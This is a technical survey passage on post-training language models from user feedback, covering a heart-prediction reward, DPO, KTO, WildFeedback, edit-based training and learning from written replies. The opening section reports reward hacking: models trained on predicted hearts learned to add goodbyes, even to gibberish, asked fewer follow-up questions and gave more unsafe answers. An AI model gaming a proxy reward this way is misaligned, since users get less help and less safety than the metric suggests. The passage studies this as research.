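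The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using best-of-4 training with a KL penalty for around 10,000 steps. Each version had three tasks, each with its own reward model and prompts, so each reply received a score for one goal rather than a sum of helpfulness and approval as in the example above. The goals competed because all three tasks changed the same model. Helpfulness used instruction and reasoning prompts from annotators and users, safety used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and P[Love] used prompts from live traffic. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

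An A/B test then compared the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is relative to a base rate of about 0.1%, so hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million responses. The moderate version gained about 97 hearts per million, with a 95% interval from 7 to 187. That interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although many came from the same users.

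Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, which means the baseline's answer would win about 56% of the time.

The hearts came partly from a more cheerful tone, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Training also produced a lot of goodbyes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often close a conversation with a heart. The aggressive version said goodbye to users who had typed gibberish, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. For each additional heart,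 the aggressive version produced about 74 additional responses containing "bye". Some of those may have been appropriate, but the policy had clearly learned a behavior that was correlated with hearts in the training data and did little to cause them.

P[Love] also conflicted with safety. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, so the classifier gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Unsafe answers still rose by more than a percentage point in both trained versions. P[Love] was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone.

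To stop the goodbyes, they suggest that future work try a gate like the one in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, which would count P[Love] only for responses with a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would still be rewarded at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting. Meta's chat-character team also tried predicting hearts, but selected training examples using only predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation. Nie and colleagues describe the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

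## Training directly on preference pairs, single ratings and edits

Reinforcement learning from users' judgements requires training a reward model and then the policy. Since 2023, developers have had the simpler option of skipping the reward model and training the policy directly on people's judgements, with a loss not much more complicated than that of supervised fine-tuning. The main methods differ in the data they need: a preference between two responses, a rating of a single response, or a response and the user's edit of it.

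### Deriving DPO

The best-known of these methods is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, this time with the scaling factor written out:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, so the formula is no use for building the policy directly. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

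r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, and put the policy in training, π, in place of π*. The Bradley–Terry loss then becomes the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

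Suppose training has made draft B of the landlord email 12 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and draft A half as probable. The logarithms of these ratios are 2.48 and −0.69. Multiplying their difference by β = 0.1 gives 0.32, which corresponds to a 58% chance that the user prefers B and a loss of 0.55. Before training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, the chance was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

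To get from 58% to 90%, the ratio for B would have to be about 3.5 billion times the ratio for A. If each draft has 100 tokens, it is enough to make every token in B 12% more probable and every token in A 10% less probable.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by the probability the policy gives to the wrong choice, which is 0.42 in the example. This weight is near 1 for pairs the policy confidently ranks in the wrong order and near 0 for pairs it confidently ranks in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

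The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. If draft B fell to half its original probability and draft A to a forty-eighth, the loss would still be 0.55. DPO can therefore lower the probability of a response that users liked, as long as the probability of the response they disliked falls by a larger factor, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has judged.

DPO generates no new text during training, so it needs much less compute than RLHF. In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO on summarisation and simple dialogue. Ideally, the reference model wrote both responses in every pair. When another model wrote them, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the preferred responses first and using the result as the reference model. This recommendation applies to anyone who trains an open model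 on ChatGPT's answers in WildChat.

### KTO and single ratings

DPO can't learn from a thumbs-up alone, because its loss needs a rejected response to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace the rejected response with a reference point. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to some starting point. Let *r* be log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. The loss for one response is

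- if the user marked it good: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]
- if the user marked it bad: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of *r* over responses the policy would now write. It measures how far the policy has moved overall. If training makes a praised response more probable through a change that affects everything the model writes, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves. To reduce the loss substantially, the policy has to learn what is specific to the praised response.

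Draft B had *r* = 2.48 with β = 0.1. If z₀ is 0.5 and both weights are 1, the loss is 0.45 if the user gave B a thumbs-up and 0.55 if they gave it a thumbs-down.

Calculating z₀ properly would require generating many responses at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, so the landlord request might go with an answer about pasta. They average *r* over these mismatched examples and replace a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little computation. Leaving out z₀ lowered a 7-billion-weight model's score by four percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

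KTO also gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the policy, while DPO gives them more. If β(r − z₀) is −5 for a response marked good, the policy assigns that response a far lower probability than the label suggests it should, and KTO gives it less than 3% of the influence it would have at zero. DPO gives a pair that is wrong by the same margin almost twice the weight of a pair with a margin of zero. KTO's weighting helps when the user pressed the wrong button, but when the label is right and the example is hard, the model may never learn from it.

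The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With n_D good examples and n_U bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5.

| Data | Good : bad | λ_D | λ_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs, in about the ratio found for Claude | 3 : 1 | 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Feedback extracted from LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 : 15 | 15 to 22.5 | 1 |

The range comes from benchmarks that reward good answers, and the researchers suggest giving bad examples more weight where avoiding harm matters most. The weights can't correct for differences between users who leave feedback and those who don't. If satisfied users rarely click, raising λ_D gives more weight to the few who do, whether or not they resemble other satisfied users.

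Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO mostly by splitting existing preference pairs into good and bad examples. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. For Llama 7B, they then threw away 90% of the good examples, raised λ_D to 13.33, and still got a better model than with DPO on all the pairs. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model beat the reference answers 63% of the time and the DPO model 60%, a difference within the margin of error. These results suggest that good and bad examples don't have to come in pairs. But the examples came from research datasets in which every response had a label, which isn't true of thumbs-up ratings collected from a product.

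DPO and KTO can favour different answers when users contradict each other. Suppose 60% of users prefer a direct answer, 40% prefer one with caveats, and β is 0.1. The ideal DPO policy multiplies the direct answer's relative probability by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model made the answer with caveats 100 times as probable, that answer would remain more probable even though most users prefer the direct one. KTO has no such limit and keeps moving towards the majority's choice when its weights are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage for noisy data, but acknowledge that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They recommend KTO for single ratings and for pairs with many contradictions, and DPO for pairs with few.

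### Which records contain real pairs

Most of what a product logs falls short of a real preference pair.

| Record | What it yields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers on screen | a pair | the user may choose carelessly or react to how the text appears |
| Regeneration, then a click on "better" or "worse" | a pair | the user read the answers at different times |
| Regeneration without comment | two answers, no label | the user may have wanted variety |
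| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | a rating | few users click |
| Copying an answer or accepting a code suggestion | a positive rating | no action doesn't mean dislike |
| Complaint, then a revised answer | a negative rating for the first answer | the model had more information for the revision |
| Edit | a pair | a person wrote part of the preferred text |

Logs contain many complaints that could be turned into preference pairs of original and revised drafts. A revised draft can be better because the model wrote it better or because the user supplied more information. Suppose the tenant had replied to draft A that the heating failed on Monday and that the flat is number 12. Draft B would then include both facts. Training the model to prefer B as an answer to the original request would reward it for stating a day and a flat number that the request didn't contain. With enough such pairs, the model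 could learn to make up details.

Putting the tenant's reply in the prompt for both drafts removes the unfair advantage, but the policy then learns as little from the pair as a reward model would. KTO doesn't require pairs, so draft A can be labeled a bad answer to the first request, and draft B, if the user liked it, a good answer to the longer conversation.

### WildFeedback

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs from users' complaints. They started with 148,715 WildChat conversations that had more than one exchange and used GPT-4o for most of the work.

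1. The model checks every user message against nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It found at least one in about 13% of the conversations. Its agreement with human experts was better on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) than on dissatisfaction (0.50).
2. It summarises what the user seems to want, for example concise and direct answers.
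3. The conversation up to the criticised response becomes the prompt, and the criticised response becomes the rejected one.
4. The model writes a new response with the summary of the user's wishes as its instructions, plus an instruction to be safe. This becomes the preferred response.

The first version of the data has 20,281 examples. In a second version, the model that Shi and colleagues meant to train generated both responses. It generated the preferred response with the summary and the rejected one without it.

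The model that wrote each preferred response was given a summary of the user's complaint, but the prompt in the pair stops before that complaint. Drafts A and B are hard to compare for the same reason. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two responses in 500 pairs. When it was given only the conversation, it often favoured the response written without the summary. When it was also given a checklist of the user's wishes, it chose the preferred response more than 70% of the time for pairs in which GPT-4o had written that response, and about half the time for pairs from smaller models. The researchers then discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check, which left roughly 9,000 to 12,000 pairs for each model.

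If a judge can't tell from the prompt alone which response is better, a model trained without any other context has to learn what users tend to want but don't say. That is a reasonable goal only where most users want the same thing.

Shi and colleagues trained three small models, first with SFT on the preferred responses and then with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts, with GPT-4o picking the better answers. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores, adjusted for answer length.

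| Model | Before | WildFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | UltraFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | WildFeedback, own answers | UltraFeedback, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 38.3 |

WildFeedback did better in five of the six comparisons, usually by about two points. Both datasets improved the models by much more than that, so most of the gain didn't depend on users' complaints. The two-point advantage could also come from WildChat's prompts, because the researchers didn't train on the same prompts with answers written without the summary. When Liu and colleagues ran that kind of control with SFT, the complaints helped on short questions and hurt on long, explicit ones.

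On 540 held-out WildChat prompts, Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time. The win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge was given the user's wishes as a checklist. Shi and colleagues picked test cases in which the user's wishes resembled those of others with similar requests, so the test favours a model that has learned typical preferences and doesn't measure how well the model serves users with unusual ones.

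### How the methods compare

Few experiments compare DPO, KTO and reinforcement learning on the same data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) came close by training the original LLaMA 7B on about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples, using DPO, KTO, and PPO with a reward model built from the same preferences. A much larger model then compared the answers with reference answers. On the kinds of prompt used in training, all the methods were about equally factual. On other kinds, DPO and KTO were the most factual, PPO and DPO were the safest, and PPO best balanced keeping answers short with offering useful alternatives when it refused a request.

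No method was best in every case, and the differences probably depend as much on the model and the settings as on the loss. The comparison also used complete pairs, so it doesn't show how well KTO works with the lopsided ratings it was designed for.

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, found a far wider gap on problems with definite answers. They took a 14-billion-weight model that had already had a short round of SFT and trained it on 3,500 cause-and-effect problems, such as using given probabilities to calculate how much a treatment changed an outcome.

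| Training | What the method received for each problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first round | – | 51.0% |
| DPO | one good and one bad solution | 52.4% |
| KTO | the same two solutions, each with its own label | 57.4% |
| SFT | one good solution | 70.2% |
| PPO | the final answer only | 92.1% |
| GRPO | the final answer only | 93.5% |

PPO and GRPO gave the policy the least information about how to solve a problem, but they let it generate its own solutions and get feedback on which ones worked. DPO and KTO trained it on solutions that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written in advance. DeepSeek-R1 was given a worked solution when writing the good examples but not the bad ones, so the pairs may have trained the policy to recognise text written with help more than to reason correctly.

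These results don't show that reinforcement learning is equally far ahead on user feedback, because the reward here came from a program that compared the final answer with the correct one and was never wrong. An email to a landlord has no single correct answer to compare against, so reinforcement learning would need a reward model, which makes errors. The benefit of training on fresh responses from the current policy does carry over. DPO can have this benefit too, if the developer regenerates and relabels the pairs during training. In the WildReward experiments, doing so scored four points higher than using pairs generated once at the start.

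### Why a DPO model makes a poor reward model

Regenerating pairs requires scoring the new responses, which a DPO-trained model seems able to do. By the derivation above, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is a reward, so every policy contains an implicit reward model. Earlier studies found that these implicit rewards ranked unfamiliar responses less accurately than separate reward models did. This was puzzling, because both can be trained from the same language model on the same pairs with the same loss.

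*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how each model computes its score. A separate reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit reward is a sum over specific tokens, and raising the probability of one token lowers the total probability of the alternatives at that position. If users liked an email that begins "The heating is broken", training raises the score of those words and can lower the score of "My radiators have stopped working".

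The researchers showed this by training models to prefer four hand-written ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model scored 100% on those same wordings. On paraphrases, the separate reward models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored 2%, ranking almost every pair the wrong way round.

The effect is smaller with ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

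| Test | Separate reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row shows the opposite, and the researchers don't settle why implicit rewards sometimes cope better with a new subject. They rule out one popular explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. The implicit reward model identified the correct route 99.3% of the time but couldn't produce any correct routes.

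Good answers to everyday requests vary widely in wording, so when scoring them for rejection sampling, a developer with preference pairs from users is safer training a separate reward model on those pairs than reusing the DPO policy. Razin and colleagues add that reliance on particular words might also explain why DPO sometimes produces worse policies than RLHF, though they tested only the scoring.

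### Three uses of one edit

An edit contains more information than a rating because it shows what the user thought the response should have been. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can use the same edit in three ways. Suppose draft B has 60 words and the user deleted the last 12.

- **As an SFT target.** The model learns to write *y′*, the 48 words that remain.
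- **As a pair.** The edited text *y′* is the preferred response and draft B the rejected one, and the model trains on them with DPO.
- **As a cost.** The edit distance is the number of words the user inserted, deleted or replaced, here 12. Dividing by the length of the draft gives a cost of 0.2. A model can learn to predict this cost for new drafts, and reinforcement learning can then minimise it, with a KL penalty as usual.

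Each of these uses different information from the record. Most of the terms in the SFT loss are for words the model had already written. In DPO, the first 48 words are the same in both texts, so their ratios cancel, and the loss depends only on whether the email stops there or goes on to offer a phone call. The edit cost measures how much the user changed but not what they changed. If a user sends a draft unchanged, SFT trains the model to imitate it and the edit cost is zero, but the model learns nothing from DPO because the two texts are identical.

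### What the theory predicts

Misra and colleagues compare the three uses under two assumptions about users. The first is that people edit towards better text. For example, if the ideal policy would write one version three times as often as another, users are three times as likely to change the worse version into the better one as the reverse. Edits then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a lower expected edit cost in place of a higher score, which justifies using DPO on them. The second assumption is that every edit has a probability of at least γ of producing the best possible response.

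SFT on edits can then close only part of the gap to the ideal policy. If the distance between the original policy and the ideal one is *D*, a policy that perfectly imitates the edited texts may still be (1 − γ)*D* away. Up to 20% of the distance can remain with γ = 0.8, and up to 90% with γ = 0.1. Collecting more edits of the same model's drafts doesn't help. To get closer, the developer would have to release the improved model, collect edits of its drafts and train again. With γ = 0.1, ten such rounds would still leave up to 35% of the original distance.

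The other two uses have no such floor, but they may need much more data.

| Use of the edit | Error left with unlimited data | What makes it need more data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT target | up to (1 − γ)*D* | a larger set of possible policies |
| Pair for DPO | none | pairs that say little about the responses other policies would give |
| Cost for reinforcement learning | none | an original model that rarely writes what the ideal one would, or a complicated cost |

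So SFT should do well when users fix everything, and DPO should have the advantage when they fix only the worst faults. These assumptions are optimistic, because people often leave a mediocre draft alone to avoid the chore of rewriting it. Edit distance also doesn't distinguish important edits from laborious ones. Inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an email, but it counts as a one-word edit.

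### Edit costs with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on writing emails and summarising articles. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen3 32B simulated the users. Each simulated user had preferences, such as a structured text with a professional greeting and closing, that depended on the type of source article. The drafting model was not given the preferences or the type of article, so it had to infer both from the edits.

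Some simulated users edited fully, changing a draft until it met every preference. Others edited partly, picking a few preferences at random each time and ignoring the rest. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user and trained models on each of the four sets. They then measured the average edit cost over 200 new requests, using a simulated user who always edited fully. A cost can exceed 1 because a user may add more words than the draft contained.

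| Method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for SFT fit the theory. On summaries, SFT cut the cost by nearly half when trained on full edits and barely reduced it when trained on partial ones. DPO did better than SFT with partial edits on both tasks. But it also did better with full edits on emails, so knowing how complete users' edits are isn't enough to choose between the two methods.

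On summaries with full edits, DPO left users with more editing work than the untrained model did, possibly in part because it often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, despite a search for better settings. The researchers cut off every method's output once it had repeated itself for 200 characters, so DPO's figure of 1.08 for editing work already includes some repair. Adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss reduced that figure to 0.21. DPO alone can lower its loss without making the edited text more probable, and the SFT term probably helps by rewarding that text directly.

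The combined loss does not always help either. On emails with partial edits, it did no better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect the cause was the weight on the SFT term, which they had chosen by how well the model predicted a held-out set of edits. Summaries from the model trained with the combined loss also show that it had learned some preferences without learning when they applied. It wrote one summary as questions and answers for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and wrote plain prose for another user who wanted questions and answers.

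They did not test reinforcement learning on the edit cost. Their theoretical version assumes the highest cost consistent with the data to guard against errors, which is impractical to compute for a large model. It is still unknown how well edit distance works as a reward in practice.

### Letting new edits choose the model

Since no training method won on every task, Misra and colleagues also tried keeping the SFT, DPO and combined models and choosing among them as new edits came in. They used a bandit algorithm, which balances using the option that has worked best so far against trying the others. Before request *t*, it calculates for each model

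average cost so far − α √(log t / N)

where *N* is the number of times it has used that model and α sets how much it explores. It then uses the model with the lowest result. The subtraction favours models it has rarely tried. In this invented example, α is 0.2 and the algorithm has handled 100 requests.

| Model | Times used | Average cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
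| SFT | 5 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 15 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The algorithm uses the SFT model next because five requests are too few to be sure that it is worse than the combined model. If the SFT model's average stays near 0.40 with the new edits, the algorithm soon goes back to the combined model.

The bandit didn't have the lowest cost in any of the four settings, because it always sends some requests to worse models while it explores. Its purpose is to avoid the worst outcomes. Misra and colleagues measured how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting. The gap was 0.159 for the bandit and 0.161 for the combined loss, practically a tie, compared with 0.58 for SFT and 0.87 for DPO. When a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the final tests, the gaps were 0.086 for the bandit and 0.096 for the combined loss. The bandit needs no further training, and a company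 can use it without knowing in advance how thoroughly its users edit. However, the company has to keep several models running, and some users get drafts from a model that the company already has reason to think is worse.

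## Learning from users' written replies

### What a score leaves out

A thumbs-down on draft A of the landlord email could mean that it was too long, too meek or wrong about the heating. The tenant's reply, "Shorter, and don't apologise", identifies two faults and how to correct each, and its silence on everything else suggests that the rest of the draft was acceptable. A reward model reduces all this to a single score, say 0.3, and might give the same score to a short, firm email with the wrong address. In GRPO, that score then counts against every token of draft A, including those in the accurate sentences about the heating.

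Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much more detailed feedback helps a model repair responses, using responses they had corrupted on purpose. A small model repaired 49.2% of a sample without help, 59.5% when told only that the response was wrong, 65.9% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. Telling the model only that the response was wrong, which is all that a thumbs-down conveys, gave about a third of the improvement that came from telling it how to fix the response.

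A user's reply comes after the response it criticises, so the model won't have one when it first answers the next user. Training therefore has to change that first answer. Researchers have tried rewriting the response, treating the reply as a description of the response, and measuring how the reply changes the model's own probabilities.

### Rewriting the response

Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). One version of it turns users' replies into preference pairs.

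1. A classifier finds messages in which the user tries again and gives some feedback.
2. The model reads the conversation, its own response and the user's message, then writes a revised response.
3. A reward model scores both responses. The software discards the revision if it scores lower than the original, and a further filter removes low-quality examples.
4. The model summarises the user's preferences from their past conversations. Jin and colleagues call this summary a persona.
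5. DPO trains the model to prefer the revision to the original, with the persona *p* added to the prompt. The loss is the usual one with (*x*, *p*) in place of *x*.

As in WildFeedback, the preferred response uses information from the complaint that the original prompt lacks, but here the persona adds some of that information to the prompt. If the prompt says that this tenant likes brief, businesslike drafts, the model can learn to apply that preference to emails without learning that everyone shares it. When Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 36.0% favoured concise answers and 49.9% favoured expansive ones, so teaching the model to give everyone shorter answers would serve many users poorly.

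The second version of RLHI covers requests where the user didn't reply to the model's response. The model writes 64 responses to each request, and a reward model scores them using both the request and the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair for DPO, with new pairs generated as the policy changes. Jin and colleagues gave the personas to an existing reward model instead of training one for each user, so the same email could score well for one tenant and badly for another.

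They tested both versions on held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, and the first two columns give the percentage of comparisons the model won. In this test the models saw only the current conversation, with no persona.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Overall preference | Fit to the user | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
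| None | 32.5 | 38.2 | 20.9 |
| New answers written without the user's reply | 46.3 | 52.5 | 34.7 |
| Answers revised using the reply | 52.0 | 54.6 | 35.2 |
| Best and worst of 64, ordinary reward | 47.9 | 52.7 | 77.0 |
| Best and worst of 64, reward that reads the persona | 51.3 | 61.0 | 77.9 |

Training on revisions (third row) raised overall preference by 19.5 points, but training on new answers written without the reply (second row) raised it by 13.8, so the reply added only 5.7. On AlpacaEval, it added half a point. The filter in step 3 mattered far more than the reply. Without the filter, the revisions improved the results on WildChat users by only 2.5 points, compared with about 23 with it. The filter may be needed partly because the users had been complaining about ChatGPT's answers, while the model was revising Llama's.

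The persona had its largest effect on fit to the user, which was 8.3 points higher than with the ordinary reward. That figure needs some caution because o3 judged fit against its own summary of the user's history, and the users never saw the answers. Ten people who compared answers preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases, but they didn't compare the RLHI models with models trained without the replies.

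Jin and colleagues also tried the first version on mathematics. Simulated users pointed to the step that looked wrong in each of 10,000 faulty solutions, without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. It would again help to know how much the model would have gained by simply trying the problems again.

### Answering under stated feedback

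Rewriting a response means generating more text, and the new version may change things the user never mentioned. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* avoids both problems by leaving the response as it is. The software puts the feedback before the request, between special markers, and trains the model with the SFT loss to produce the response that received that feedback. Draft A becomes a correct example of an email that gets the reply "Shorter, and don't apologise". The trained model is called a feedback-conditional policy. To use it, the developer puts favourable feedback before a new request, and the model writes the kind of response that would receive such feedback.

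With unlimited data, training on responses from the reference model leads to

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × P(c | x, y)

where *c* is the feedback and P(c | x, y) is the chance that response *y* would receive it. Suppose the reference model writes a long landlord email 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time. If users call 50% of the short emails and 2% of the long ones "brief and clear", the two products are 0.05 and 0.018. Putting "brief and clear" before the request therefore raises the share of short emails from 10% to 74%.

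Even a bad response is useful under this scheme, because its feedback labels it as bad. The researchers used MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, to check that the model had learned the difference between good and bad responses. The model solved 68.5% of the problems after favourable feedback and 17.1% after feedback that called the response incoherent. After feedback that mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of its answers contained code, compared with 22.7% after favourable feedback.

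In a second stage of training, the model is prompted with favourable feedback, such as "accurate and clear", and generates responses meant to fit it. New feedback is then collected on those responses, and the model trains on each response paired with its new feedback. If the new feedback calls a response verbose, that response goes into the training data as an example of a verbose one.

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Average over five mathematics benchmarks |
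|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |

GPT-5-nano wrote the feedback and also gave the scores for GRPO, so the last two rows compare written feedback with scores from the same model. The written feedback did about as well. The feedback-conditional policy reached this accuracy with lower scores from GPT-5-nano than GRPO did, which suggests that it exploited the scorer less, a possible advantage. Mathematics may also be an unfavourable test for written feedback, since what matters most about a solution is whether it is right.

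Praise for concision made training unstable. When the favourable examples included it, the model wrote shorter answers, received more such praise and trained on those answers, so its responses kept shrinking. The researchers had to remove comments about length. A product team could hardly do the same without discarding one of the most common things users ask for.

Real users also write little praise, which the second stage needs to put in front of requests. A developer could write the praise by hand, for example "Short, and no needless apology", but the model would have to infer its meaning from examples of the opposite complaint.

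### Comparing the model with and without the reply

Kleine Buening and colleagues start from the observation that a model can often correct itself once it has read the user's reply. They use the corrected behaviour as a target for the same model without the reply, a method known as self-distillation. (Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities.)

The software first adds the reply *o* to the original prompt, labelled as a future message from the user that should guide the answer. It then runs the old response through the model again and records the probability of each token. The model with the reply in its prompt is called the hindsight policy. For token wᵢ, the advantage is

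Aᵢ = log [π(wᵢ | x, o, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) / π(wᵢ | x, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)]

Training therefore reinforces tokens that become more probable in hindsight and suppresses those that become less probable.

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented.

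| Token | Without the objection | With the objection | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.63 | −0.11 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the answer should have ended. After a comma the sentence has to continue, so the user's objection makes less difference to the later words. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, including "YES".

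The advantage, averaged over all the tokens the policy might write at a given point, equals the negative of the KL divergence between the policy and the hindsight policy. It reaches its maximum of zero when the model behaves the same without the reply as it would with it. The method needs only one more pass over existing text, with no reward model, preference pairs or newly written responses.

It also doesn't need a separate step to find the feedback in a log. When a user asked for an email to be more formal, the advantages were strongly negative on words such as "Hey" and "Just", but when the next message was an unrelated arithmetic problem, they were close to zero throughout. These examples are hand-picked, and some replies fall between the two. If the tenant had replied to draft A with the date the heating failed, a blank left for the date would probably have become less likely in hindsight.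 Training would then discourage the blank, even though leaving one was right.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method maximises the user's unstated satisfaction under idealised assumptions. One assumption is that the hindsight policy treats the reply as evidence of which response came before it. Taken literally, this would make the policy favour the kind of response the user complained about, because an apologetic draft is the most likely to provoke "don't apologise". A feedback-conditional policy does work this way, so it needs favourable feedback in the prompt. Self-distillation instead presents the complaint as guidance, which steers the model away from apologising. Its success therefore depends more on how well the model follows corrections than on the proof.

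The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. Each cell gives the score before and after.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Hard mathematics and coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
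| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval, but its score on the hard prompts fell. The researchers also used this model to choose the learning rate, so its 8.2-point gain may be less typical than the gains of one to three points elsewhere. The IFEval improvements are tiny. Qwen3-8B's 1.1-point gain corresponds to about six of the 541 prompts.

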